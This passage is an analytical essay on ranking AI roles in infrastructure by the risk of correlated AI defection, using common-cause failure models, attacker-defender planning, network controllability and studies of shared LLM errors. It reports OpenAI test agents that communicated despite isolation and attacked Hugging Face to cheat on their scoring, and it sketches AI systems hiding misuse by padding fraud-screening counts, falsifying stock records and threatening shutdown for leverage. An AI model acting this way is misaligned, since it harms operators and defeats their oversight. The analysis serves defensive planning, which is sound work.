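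| Sector | Total loss per unit of direct loss | AI share | Total loss if the sector's AI systems stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.21 | 5% | 0.11 |
| Communications | 1.82 | 40% | 0.73 |
| Finance | 1.00 | 80% | 0.80 |

The order of the sectors reverses. An electricity failure would still do the most harm, but AI systems do too little of the sector's work to cause much of that harm. Electricity would rank first only if its AI share rose above about 36%.

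Finance's rank above communications is much less certain, because communications would overtake finance at an AI share of 44%. Few surveys of AI use are precise enough to distinguish 40% from 44%, especially if one regulator counted use cases and another counted decisions.

The table also assumes that all the work AI systems contribute to would stop without them. That is wrong where the systems only give advice, since the people doing the work can carry on. Suppose most of the AI in finance only advises, so that 5% of the sector's work would stop, compared with 15% in communications and all of the 5% in electricity. The total losses become 0.05 for finance, 0.27 for communications and 0.11 for electricity. Finance falls from first place to last, although the number of AI systems in each sector is unchanged.

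Estimating the direct loss from AI's share of a sector's work can also give too low a figure. AI systems might do 5% of the work in the electricity sector, but if that 5% includes deciding which power stations start each morning, the rest of the sector depends on it, and an estimated direct loss of 5% would be far too low. An analyst would need to treat such a function as a separate sector with its own links to the others.

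The same table can include AI development. If a short interruption in a laboratory's research would cause no losses in other sectors, AI development's total loss per unit of direct loss is 1, the same as for finance. AI development then scores 0.26 and ranks third, ahead of electricity, using Anthropic's figure for work that Claude leads. It scores more than 0.90 and ranks first using the figure that also includes work where Claude collaborates.

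## Shared models and combined failures

Network scores and input-output models both miss cases where two failures together cause more damage than the sum of their separate losses, as when two systems back each other up. This matters little if the systems rarely fail together, but systems that run on the same AI model may fail together often.

### Two backups and one model

Suppose a hospital uses three AI systems. System A schedules oxygen deliveries, System B can take over that schedule immediately if A stops, and System C books appointments. The losses below are in arbitrary units.

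| What stops | Loss |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0 |
| C alone | 10 |
| C and either A or B | 10 |
| A and B | 100 |
| All three | 110 |

Ranked one at a time, C comes first, and A and B tie for last. But suppose A and B come from different companies that built on the same model, while C runs on another. If the shared model stops serving the hospital, the loss is 100, compared with 10 if C's model stops. The hospital has contracts with two suppliers for its oxygen schedule, so its managers may believe they have a backup.

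A defender could try to fix the ranking by splitting the joint loss equally between A and B, which gives each of them 50 and leaves C with 10. If the hospital can afford manual fallbacks for two roles, it would then choose A and B, and would still lose 10 whenever C failed. Fallbacks for A and C would prevent every loss in the table, because B does no harm by failing alone.

Averaging losses over many combinations of failures, as Roy and Hylviu did for power and communication components, can also hide a pair of systems that back each other up. Suppose a company has forty systems. A and B back each other up, so stopping only one causes no loss, but stopping both causes a loss of 100. Each of the other 38 causes a loss of 10 when it stops. Over all the pairs that include it, A's average loss is 12.3, and so is B's, while each of the other 38 averages 19.5. A and B therefore rank last, although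 no other pair causes a loss of more than 20.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers met this problem long before AI, because the spare pump in a power station is often the same make as the main one. Their usual tool is the beta factor, which Fleming introduced. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls it the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The model splits each component's failure rate, λ, into independent failures and common-cause events that bring down the whole group:

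λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf, and β = λ_ccf / λ.

The beta factor, β, is therefore the share of a component's failures that also hit every other component in its group.

Suppose A and B each fail with probability 0.01 in a given month. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same month with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a tenth of each system's failures instead come from a shared event, that event happens with probability 0.001, and each system has a further 0.009 chance of failing by itself. The probability that both fail is then about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.0011, which is about 11 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the shared event.

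| β | Both of two systems fail | All three of three systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.00020 | 0.00010 |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 0.00100 |
| 50% | 0.00502 | 0.00500 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding a third system makes a total failure a hundred times rarer if the systems are independent. If β is 10%, it makes a total failure only about 7% rarer, so the hospital would gain little by buying another scheduler built on the same model.

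The factor β can also change the ranking. C's expected loss is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a month. If A and B fail independently, the expected loss from both failing together is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 a month, so C ranks higher. If β is 10%, the pair's expected loss rises to 0.108, which is more than C's. The two are equal when β is about 9%.

That is close to the values engineers use. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the typical range for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. It labels 5% as realistic, 20% as poorly separated and 50% as stressed. Two AI systems built on the same model share most of their design, so the higher values seem a better starting point than the typical range.

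### Estimating the shared fraction

One way to choose β is to grade the equipment, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) does for digital safety systems in nuclear power plants. The analyst grades the system in each of eight categories, converts the grades into points, and divides the total by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.001, for the best grade in every category, to 0.3, for the worst. The paper presents this method as simple to apply and more structured than plain judgement. But a maximum of 0.3 is probably too low for two AI roles that run on one model with similar instructions, because β could be close to 1 if the fault is in the model itself.

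β is hard to estimate from experience. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers usually know a component's total failure rate well but have very little information on the common-cause part. Even with a β of 10%, A and B would both fail in the same month only about once in 77 years, so the hospital could not tell from its own records whether β was 10% or 1%.

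A company could test how often two systems fail together by giving them the same 1,000 difficult cases. If each system makes 50 errors and the errors are independent, both should fail on about two or three cases. If both fail on 20, they share 40% of their errors. This can measure unintentional errors but not defection, which a system could hide during the test.

The analyst also has to decide which systems form a group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a group as components with a high potential for shared failure, usually because they have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. NRC staff have identified a need for revised guidance on how to form these groups and how to treat failures shared between separate reactor units. Failures shared between units are the closest thing in nuclear safety to an AI failure shared by several firms.

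An AI system can belong to several groups at once, because it may share a model with some systems, a data centre with others and an update schedule with others. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* handles overlapping groups by giving each its own β. Suppose 10% of A and B's failures come from their shared model and 2% from their shared data centre. Moving B to a different model would cut the chance that both fail in a month from about 0.0013 to 0.0003, but would not change the data centre's contribution.

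### When an adversary picks the failures

The beta factor treats failures as chance events, but AI systems that turned on their operators might choose when and where to do so. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have studied a similar problem with human attackers, using a method called attacker-defender optimisation. It models an intelligent attacker and a defender who act in turn, each with full knowledge of what the other has done. Salmerón, Wood and Baldick applied the method to power grids in 2004, and *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) extended it to cases such as an oil reserve and a stretch of border.

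The defender first chooses what to protect. The attacker then disables a limited number of unprotected items, picking the most harmful combination, and the operator runs whatever is left as well as possible. To choose, the defender finds the most harmful attack that could follow each possible protection, then picks the protection for which that attack does the least harm. The table shows this comparison for the hospital, which has the resources for one manual fallback.

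| Role with a fallback | Worst loss if one role fails | Worst loss if two roles fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| A (or B) | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 100 |

The fallback belongs with C if only one role can fail, but with A or B if two can. The worst pair, A and B, does not include C, the worst single role. A defender who started from C and added whichever role did the most further damage would therefore find a loss of 10 and miss the loss of 100.

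Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible, so researchers use optimisation. Forty systems form 780 pairs but almost 848 million groups of ten. Grouping the systems by model makes the problem much smaller. If the forty systems run on five models, there are only 31 combinations of models to check. If an extra failure never reduces the loss, the worst case for a model is that every system running on it fails at once.

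Participants in the red-team exercises in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* relied on public data to model a real infrastructure system and look for weaknesses. A company doing this for its AI roles would need its own records, because public sources seldom reveal which AI model a system runs on.

### Why threat scores mislead

Security planners often score a risk by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this formula, partly because it uses a fixed probability of attack even though an intelligent adversary adapts to the defences.

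Suppose an analyst thinks that an attacker will choose role X with probability 0.8 and role Y with probability 0.2. An attack on either role succeeds half the time, and a successful attack costs the company 100. X's risk score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 and Y's is 10, so the company pays to make X completely safe and expects its total risk to fall from 50 to 10. But an attacker who notices the change will choose Y every time, which raises Y's score to 50 and leaves the total risk unchanged.

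An AI system that defected only when it expected to succeed would behave similarly, avoiding the roles people watched most closely. The crude leverage estimate has no term for the chance of misuse, and Cox's criticism is a good reason not to add one. *Moving Away From Threat Based Analysis*, a set of slides on infrastructure, proposes planning for a hypothetical intelligent adversary that uses a limited capability to do as much damage as possible. Its key concepts include the problems with prioritised lists.

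Planning for the worst case has drawbacks too. If A and B are independent, they fail together a hundred times less often than C fails, so a hospital that looked only at the worst pair would neglect its most likely breakdown. The method may also overestimate an adversary, because a defecting AI system might not see the whole hospital or know which fallbacks existed. A defender probably needs both calculations, using expected losses to plan maintenance and worst cases to plan fallbacks against defection.

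### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Running A and B on models from different companies works as a remedy only if those models fail independently, and the evidence so far suggests that their ordinary mistakes are far from independent.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

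| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Changing supplier only slightly reduced how often two models agreed when both were wrong. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often, so companies that all buy the best available systems may end up with less diverse ones.

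Models from different companies can also make the same errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

They also simulated hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. No firm intended that result or could have detected it from its own records.

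Some of this agreement may have innocent causes. Multiple-choice questions often include a tempting wrong answer, which people choose too, so models can be expected to share more errors than they would by guessing at random. If the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to pick the correct answer and be counted as making the same error. That could also explain part of the higher agreement among accurate models.

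*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts, which are closer to what an AI system might do for a grid or a hospital. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. The average was 0.78 without the questions whose answers may have been in the training data. Correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 are typical among human forecasters.

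At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the error variance by only about 15%. At 0.2, the reduction would be 53%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* calls the three models, in effect, "a single oracle with noise". The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these questions. Forecast errors are also correlated partly because forecasters are scored against the same outcomes. If two forecasters both gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would match perfectly even if they had never used the same information.

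Using different models can raise the chance that something goes wrong, even if the models fail independently. Suppose two roles can each do harm without the other, and each model has a 0.01 chance of going wrong. If one model fills both roles, the probability that something goes wrong is 0.01. With two independent models, it is 0.0199, though the damage is usually confined to one role. Diversity is therefore most useful where one system backs up another or checks its work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family.

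### Seven hundred agents

The studies of shared errors concern wrong answers. The closest evidence on AI systems acting together against their operator's wishes comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 communicated with one another anyway. About 700 of those joined the attack, or 58% of the agents in contact and a few per cent of all the agents launched. Some agents risked failing their own task to take part in experiments whose results would help the others.

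The alpha-factor model describes partial failures of a group better than the beta-factor model, which assumes that a common cause brings down the entire group. The alpha-factor model assigns a separate fraction to failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group, but a defender would have to estimate all those fractions from very little data.

The agents ran on more than one model. The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* (2026) reports that one unreleased OpenAI model drove the attack, while another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the malicious activity. Sharing a model was not enough to make an agent join. The agents that joined had been in contact with others, so the event was partly a cascade, with recruitment spreading from agent to agent. Cutting off contact between AI systems could slow such a cascade, but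 it would not stop systems from reaching the same decision separately.

The attack seems to have had a narrow motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat on it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her personal judgement, not a finding of the investigation.

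The investigation also had a shared-model problem. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too many transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific cases of GPT-5.6 Sol lying but were not confident that they would have detected any. A small fraction of the agents' activity was also missing from their data. The town in the earlier examples would have the same problem if it used one model both to run its pumps and to investigate why they stopped.

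### From one firm to many

Neither kind of evidence shows that a correlated defection across many firms' AI systems would happen. Although the error studies cover models from different companies, they measure mistakes rather than deliberate acts. The Hugging Face attack was deliberate, but it involved only one firm's agents, which were pursuing a goal given to them in one set of tests.

Whether shared errors make shared defection more likely depends on what causes the errors. Similar training data and methods could make models err together, and those methods might also give them similar motives. But models may also err together because some questions are hard for anyone, in which case a defender can't infer anything about motives from the correlation. Kim and colleagues found higher agreement among models with the same developer or architecture, which fits the first explanation. However,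 their measures of accuracy and shared characteristics explained only 34% to 61% of the variation in agreement.

The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reported similar hacking incidents in the weeks after OpenAI's. These incidents suggest that separately developed models can behave in similar ways during testing, but they aren't evidence that models from different firms acted at the same time or cooperated. The reports may also have come close together mainly because firms searched their records after OpenAI's disclosure, rather than because the incidents happened around the same time.

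Christiano's scenario needs less coordination than the Hugging Face attack did, because a public event such as a war could prompt many systems to defect without communicating. No existing test measures how likely that is, but a defender often doesn't need an exact figure. In the hospital example, the oxygen pair outranks the booking system at any β above about 9%, so the hospital only has to judge whether more than one failure in eleven would be shared. That seems likely for two systems on one model, and for two models from different firms the evidence on errors is at least strong enough to reject the assumption that β is zero.

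### Links that older maps leave out

Researchers have recently begun to apply these ideas to infrastructure. In August 2026, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure. They argue that AI adds links between services that the four classical types of dependency do not fully capture. For example, if several operators use the same model, one compromise of that model can reach all of them at once.

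The review describes three other ways AI could spread failures. A manipulated demand forecast could lead to bad decisions about which power stations to run and cause a wider outage. Failures could also spread through software links faster than people can respond, whereas physical failures may take hours to spread, leaving operators time to act. Automatic protection systems could also amplify a disturbance by reacting to each other.

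Thapa and colleagues argue that AI worsens an existing problem of shared dependency, because more organisations now reuse the same models and only a few suppliers provide them. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage was an earlier example of this problem in ordinary software.

There is little evidence behind these arguments. Of the 226 sources the review kept, 157 concern new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread sparse and say that such cascades are difficult to observe and confirm. They also warn that the counts reflect what researchers have published, not how often incidents happen.

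The review's scope makes it less useful for judging AI defection. It considers human adversaries, such as criminals, insiders and states. It excluded speculative discussions of AI risk without a concrete mechanism affecting infrastructure, and its main literature search ended in January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face attack. The small number of sources on spread is therefore weak evidence of how much researchers know about AI systems that defect on their own.

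*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, comes closer to that question. It mainly uses invented scenarios to identify risks that arise when AI agents interact. In its scenario of an AI-run power grid, trading agents copy each other and make prices swing, sellers collude without an explicit agreement, and agents develop their own ways of communicating. About seven months after the study came out, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, though in a test and not in a power grid. The study lists patterns to look for but does not estimate how often they would occur.

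To rank its models instead of its roles, a company first has to know which model each role uses. Thapa and colleagues report that tools for listing the components of an AI system are still immature, and that employees sometimes use unapproved AI services. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists have started checking the oxygen order with a public chatbot whenever A looks wrong, and the chatbot is not among the three AI systems in the hospital's inventory. If it runs on the same model as A and B, the hospital has lost its last independent check.

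## Disruption compared with control

Most infrastructure measures start with a stoppage, such as a substation burning out, a sector losing output, or a fault in one model taking down two oxygen schedulers. An AI system that acted against its operator might stop working, or it might keep working and use its role for other purposes. A critic could therefore argue that tools built around stoppages measure the wrong thing.

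### Four premises

The critic's argument runs as follows.

1. Infrastructure tools score a role by the harm that follows when its function stops.
2. An AI system that turns on its operator can misuse a role while the function keeps running.
3. This misuse can do serious harm before people notice and correct it.
4. The roles that allow the most harm in this way are not the roles whose stoppage does the most harm.

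Conclusion: infrastructure tools put AI roles in the wrong order.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but without it the tools could still produce the right order.

Premise 1 is close to true. In the coupled-network models, a node either works or fails. The inoperability model measures lost output, and the leverage estimate starts from the daily loss if a function stopped. The main exceptions are CISA's definition of a critical function, which also covers corruption of the function, and Veetil's model of sanctions, in which suppliers keep producing but sell elsewhere. Whether the other premises hold depends on the role.

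Suppose a bank makes 200,000 payments a day using two AI systems. The settlement system sends approved payments to other banks, and the screening system holds back about 1,000 a day that look fraudulent. If settlement stopped, staff would need two days to start sending payments by hand, and the bank would lose 100 units a day until then. If screening stopped, the bank would return to its old fixed rules within a day and lose 5 units to extra fraud.

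The screening system could also keep running and hold 40 more payments a day, all from one wholesaler to its suppliers. The suppliers would stop delivering, and the wholesaler would lose 30 units a day. The number of held payments normally varies by about 32 from day to day, so 40 more would not stand out on any one day. They would stand out over a month, unless the system also let 40 suspicious payments through each day to keep the total at 1,000. The wholesaler would complain, but the bank's staff would find a plausible fraud warning on every held payment. If they needed 20 days to work out what was happening, premises 2 and 3 would hold.

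The settlement system is much harder to misuse unnoticed if the receiving banks check their records against the sender's every night. Premise 4 therefore holds as well, because the system that would do little harm if it stopped can do the most damage while running.

A food distributor might use one AI system to run its warehouse machinery and another to divide scarce goods between shops and hospitals. If the machinery stopped, the distributor would lose 40 units a day for three days, until staff could load lorries by hand. If the allocation system stopped, staff would reuse last week's allocation and the distributor would lose 2 units.

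The allocation system could instead favour a few shops, send the hospitals a third less than their share and report a false shortage, doing 25 units of harm a day. But the hospitals can phone the warehouse and ask someone to count the pallets. If discovering the misuse takes three days and replacing the system takes one more, the harm is 100 units, slightly less than the harm from stopped machinery. Premise 4 still holds, because the role most open to misuse is not the one whose stoppage does the most harm. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because stopping the machinery is still the most harmful thing either system could do, so a ranking by stoppage puts the right role first. The critic also has to show that misuse would do more harm than a stoppage, as it does at the bank.

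| Role | Harm if it stops | Harm if misused while running |
|---|---|---|
| Payment settlement | 100 × 2 days = 200 | About 0 |
| Fraud screening | 5 × 1 day = 5 | 30 × 21 days = 630 |
| Warehouse machinery | 40 × 3 days = 120 | About 0 |
| Stock allocation | 2 × 1 day = 2 | 25 × 4 days = 100 |

If the stock count also came from the allocation system, discovery might take 20 days, as at the bank, and the harm would rise to 525. The critic's argument is therefore strongest where an AI system produces the records that people use to check it.

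### Stopping as a threat

A defender of the infrastructure tools can reply that the power to stop an essential service is itself a form of control. A system that could stop a bank's payments could demand something in return for not doing so. The bank would have reason to concede anything that cost it less than the stoppage, so the estimated loss from the stoppage is a rough upper limit on what the threat is worth. On this view, a ranking by stoppage losses is also a ranking of bargaining power.

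Restoration time limits that power. The threat to settlement is worth 200 units if staff need two days to take over, and 50 if they need half a day. The threat also shrinks during negotiations if staff start preparing when the demand arrives. In the two-day case, it is worth 100 units after one day. Some operators could cut restoration time to hours, as the Ukrainian distributors' return to manual switching suggests. The limit doesn't hold if the bank replaces the system with another copy of the same model, which could make the same demand again.

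A threat also reveals to the operator that the system has turned against them, while quiet misuse does not, so a system may have to choose between threats and quiet misuse.

Bargaining power can exist without any threat. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. Suppose the bank's two systems run on one model and the bank can only switch them off together. Staff estimate a 30% chance that the screening system is misusing its role and will do another 630 units of harm, so the expected harm is 189 units. Switching off both systems would cause 205 units of harm, so the bank leaves them running. If staff could take over settlement in half a day, switching off would cause 55 units of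 harm and the bank would do it.

A fallback for settlement would therefore help the bank deal with misuse of screening, even if the settlement system never misbehaved. This is a good reason to keep measuring stoppages. But the reply mainly covers withholding and bargaining, and a system can deceive people or favour some of them even if stopping it would cause no disruption.

### Steering a network

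Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, defines steering without reference to anything breaking. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any starting state to any chosen state in a finite time. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, applied this definition to networks. Each node has a state, such as the amount of traffic passing through it, and each link lets one node's state change another's:

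d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*.

Here *x* lists the states, *A* contains the strengths of the links, *u* lists the signals from an outside controller, and *B* records which nodes receive them. Driver nodes are a set of nodes that give control of the whole network if each receives its own signal. Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest such set.

A chain of three nodes needs one driver node. In a car, for example, the pedals change acceleration, which changes speed, which changes position. With enough time and road, a motorist using only the pedals can reach any position at any speed.

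Now suppose one set of pedals accelerates two identical cars. This is a star, with the shared acceleration as the hub and the two speeds as the leaves. Both speeds change by the same amount, so the pedals can't bring one parked car to 30 km/h and the other to 50. The controller must send a second signal to one of the cars, which makes two driver nodes. A star with three leaves needs three driver nodes.

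A test by the engineer Rudolf Kalman confirms this by tracing a signal that enters at the first node. If every link has strength 1, the signal's pattern across the chain's three nodes is (1, 0, 0) at first, (0, 1, 0) after one link and (0, 0, 1) after two. Combinations of these patterns can produce any state. In the star, the patterns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so the signal can only move the leaves together.

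Liu and colleagues used a shortcut that doesn't require measuring link strengths and works for almost all possible strengths. The analyst finds the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. The number of driver nodes is the number of nodes minus the number of links in that set, with a minimum of one. The set can include both links in the chain, so the chain needs 3 − 2 = 1 driver node. The star's two links start at the same node, so the set can include only one of them and the star needs 3 − 1 = 2 driver nodes.

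The share of driver nodes varied enormously in real networks.

| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% |
| Ownership among US corporations | 7,253 | 82% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 32.5% |
| Relations inside a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% |

The manufacturing firm needed a single driver node because dense networks need few, and its 77 nodes had 2,228 links. Taken literally, this result means that one well-chosen employee could put every colleague into any desired state. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the method measures something narrower than influence.

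### Why driver nodes avoid hubs

Liu and colleagues found that the driver nodes used to control a network tend not to be hubs, although Albert and colleagues had made hubs look like the natural place to attack one. In two kinds of artificial network, Liu and colleagues divided the nodes into three equal groups by number of links, and the group with the fewest links contained a much larger share of driver nodes than the group with the most. In real networks, driver nodes had about as many links as the average node, or fewer.

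This is because a node with more incoming links is less likely to be a driver node, while its outgoing links make no difference, according to *controlling networks*, a page on Barabási's website. A node with many incoming links can usually receive its signal from one of them. A driver node is therefore one that the rest of the network can't steer. It may have no effect on other nodes, as when a leaf of the star is a driver node.

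The smallest set of driver nodes is therefore a poor way to rank AI roles. An isolated billing assistant would have to be a driver node because it takes no instructions, while a dispatcher that receives instructions from one system and commands ten others might not be. The smallest set is also rarely unique. *Control contribution identifies top driver nodes in complex networks* (2019) notes that some nodes appear in every possible set and others in few. In a star whose hub commands three leaves, the hub appears in all three sets and each leaf in two. Counting appearances gives a ranking, but it still measures a role's part in complete control of the network.

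A defecting AI system would seldom need complete control to cause disruption. Liu and Barabási (2015) note in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* that a star network controlled only from its hub can still be steered within a restricted set of states. A hub that controls two cars, for example, can brake both but can't make them go at different speeds. Similarly, an AI system that gives every pumping station the same order can shut off water to the whole town, even though it can't favour one district.

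The model also assumes that a node influences all its neighbours through one state. An AI dispatcher can send a different order to each crew, so it is more like an outside controller with many signals than the hub of a star. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) places the changing quantities on the links instead of the nodes and finds significantly different controllability results. That version seems closer to AI systems that exchange separate instructions, but nobody appears to have tested either version on them.

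### The objection from each node's own behaviour

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) raised a more damaging objection in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. They accepted the mathematics but noticed that, in the model, a node without a link to itself never changes state unless something else acts on it. Most real things change on their own. Animals die, molecules break down, and a nerve cell's activity returns to its baseline when it receives no input.

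In the equation, a state that fades by itself has the same effect as a link from the node to itself. If every node has such a link, these links form a largest possible set in which no two share a start or an end, and no node is left over. The network then needs only one driver node, whatever its shape.

In the two-car example, suppose the first car loses half its speed every minute and the second loses none. The controller speeds both up from rest to 40 km/h, waits a minute, and then speeds both up by 10 km/h. The first car is now doing 20 + 10 = 30 km/h and the second 40 + 10 = 50 km/h, a difference that was impossible with identical cars. Liu and Barabási also show that one self-link makes the three-node star controllable from its hub, so the two camps agree on the mathematics.

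Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one signal could steer every real network neither reasonable nor practical. They treated it as a reason to doubt the whole approach, which depends only on whether each link strength is zero. Suppose one car loses 50% of its speed each minute and another loses 49%. To get them from rest to 30 and 40 km/h, the controller would have to speed both up by 1,000 km/h, wait a minute, and then slow both by 470 km/h. The system counts as controllable, but nobody could control it in practice. Cowan and colleagues think it more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable.

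A single signal may also have to reach many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* points out that the gap between the number of separate signals and the number of nodes receiving them can be arbitrarily large. A secret instruction obeyed by forty AI systems would count as one signal, but an adversary would still need access to all forty systems, unless they ran on the same model.

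For AI roles, the dispute means that a network map alone can't show how much a system can steer, because whether a role's effects fade depends on what people do. If a buyer reviews supplier choices every Monday, the effect of a bad choice by an AI purchasing system fades within a week. If nobody reviews them, the effect persists and the next bad choice adds to it. A defender would learn more by recording which decisions each role can change, and how soon somebody would reverse a bad one, than by counting driver nodes.

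### Timing, concealment and repair

The failure models also omit an AI system's ability to choose when to cause a disruption. The pump scheduler's average loss of 20 units a day could come from losses of 80 a day during a five-day heatwave and about 19 on every other day of the year. A random fault has a 1.4% chance of starting during the heatwave, but a system that chose when to defect could always wait for it. In Christiano's scenario, the breakdown happens during a crisis. A defender planning for defection should therefore use the loss on the worst days of the year, which is four times the average in this example.

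Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting, though the steps can overlap. Concealment delays detection. An automatic limit can take effect before anyone understands the problem. For example, the bank could require a second check, independent of the screening model, whenever the system holds more than five payments from one company in a day. That would catch the wholesaler's case on the first day. Late discovery is harmful partly because some effects outlast their cause. By the time the bank releases the payments, the suppliers may have found other customers.

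Repair can also depend on the systems that need repairing. In Sienicki and Sienicki's example, a communications failure hinders emergency coordination, which delays the repair of communications. Suppose the bank needs spare computers from the distributor before it can send payments by hand, and the distributor needs casual workers, whom it pays through the bank. If only one organisation's AI systems stop, the other can help, but if both stop on the same day, neither can start recovering until the distributor finds cash to pay the workers.

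If finding cash takes five days, the distributor recovers on day 8 and the bank on day 10. The loss from the settlement system and the warehouse machinery is 100 × 10 + 40 × 8 = 1,320 units, compared with 320 for two separate stoppages. Drills held in one organisation at a time would not reveal this extra loss, because the other organisation would still be working.

### Does lasting harm need an outage?

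Sienicki and Sienicki use "existential" for three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a loss of meaningful human influence that people can't restore. They accept that failures in electricity, finance and health care could spread widely, but argue that this alone would not establish any of the three outcomes. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt. A society that has not recovered by a certain date may still be able to. They add that the network collapses Buldyrev and colleagues describe occur in models and do not establish a route to permanent loss.

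This is a sound objection to reading the top of an infrastructure ranking as a list of ways the world could end. A total outage scores high on every measure whether the town recovers in a month or never, because none of the measures accounts for whether the damage is permanent.

The same analysis makes room for permanent loss without a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent outcome into two parts:

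*P*(permanent) = *P*(catastrophe) × *P*(permanent, given the catastrophe) + *P*(permanent without a catastrophe).

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 5% chance that a catastrophe would become permanent, and a 2% chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe. The chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe is then 0.5%, and the total chance of permanent loss is 2.5%. A defender who studied only outages would examine a fifth of that risk. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the real ones.

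*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best argument that the second part is substantial. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. Past regimes have seized property and revoked rights, but they still depended on human labour, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI systems did most of the work, that dependence would no longer limit regimes. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented.

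Institutions might normally correct one another, as when voters regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with growing economic power would use it to shape policy and public opinion, which would weaken this correction. The economy might still appear to be thriving, with rapid growth and new technology, and inoperability would be zero because every service would be running.

The argument doesn't require any AI system to betray anyone, so it does not describe correlated defection. It matters here because AI systems that defected while keeping services running could produce the same outcome faster, and the measures would look just as good.

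Permanence is the weakest step in this argument too. Kulveit and colleagues grant that people might keep substantial wealth by owning capital or receiving government payments, and wealthy people with votes have ways to object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes a scenario in which people hand decisions to AI systems without challenging them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure to use AI will lose out to those who don't. That could explain why a single company gives in, but it is less convincing for a country, which can pass laws.

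Other accounts of gradual loss end in a sudden event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. If that is right, infrastructure tools could give some warning, because repeated drills would show recovery taking longer each year.

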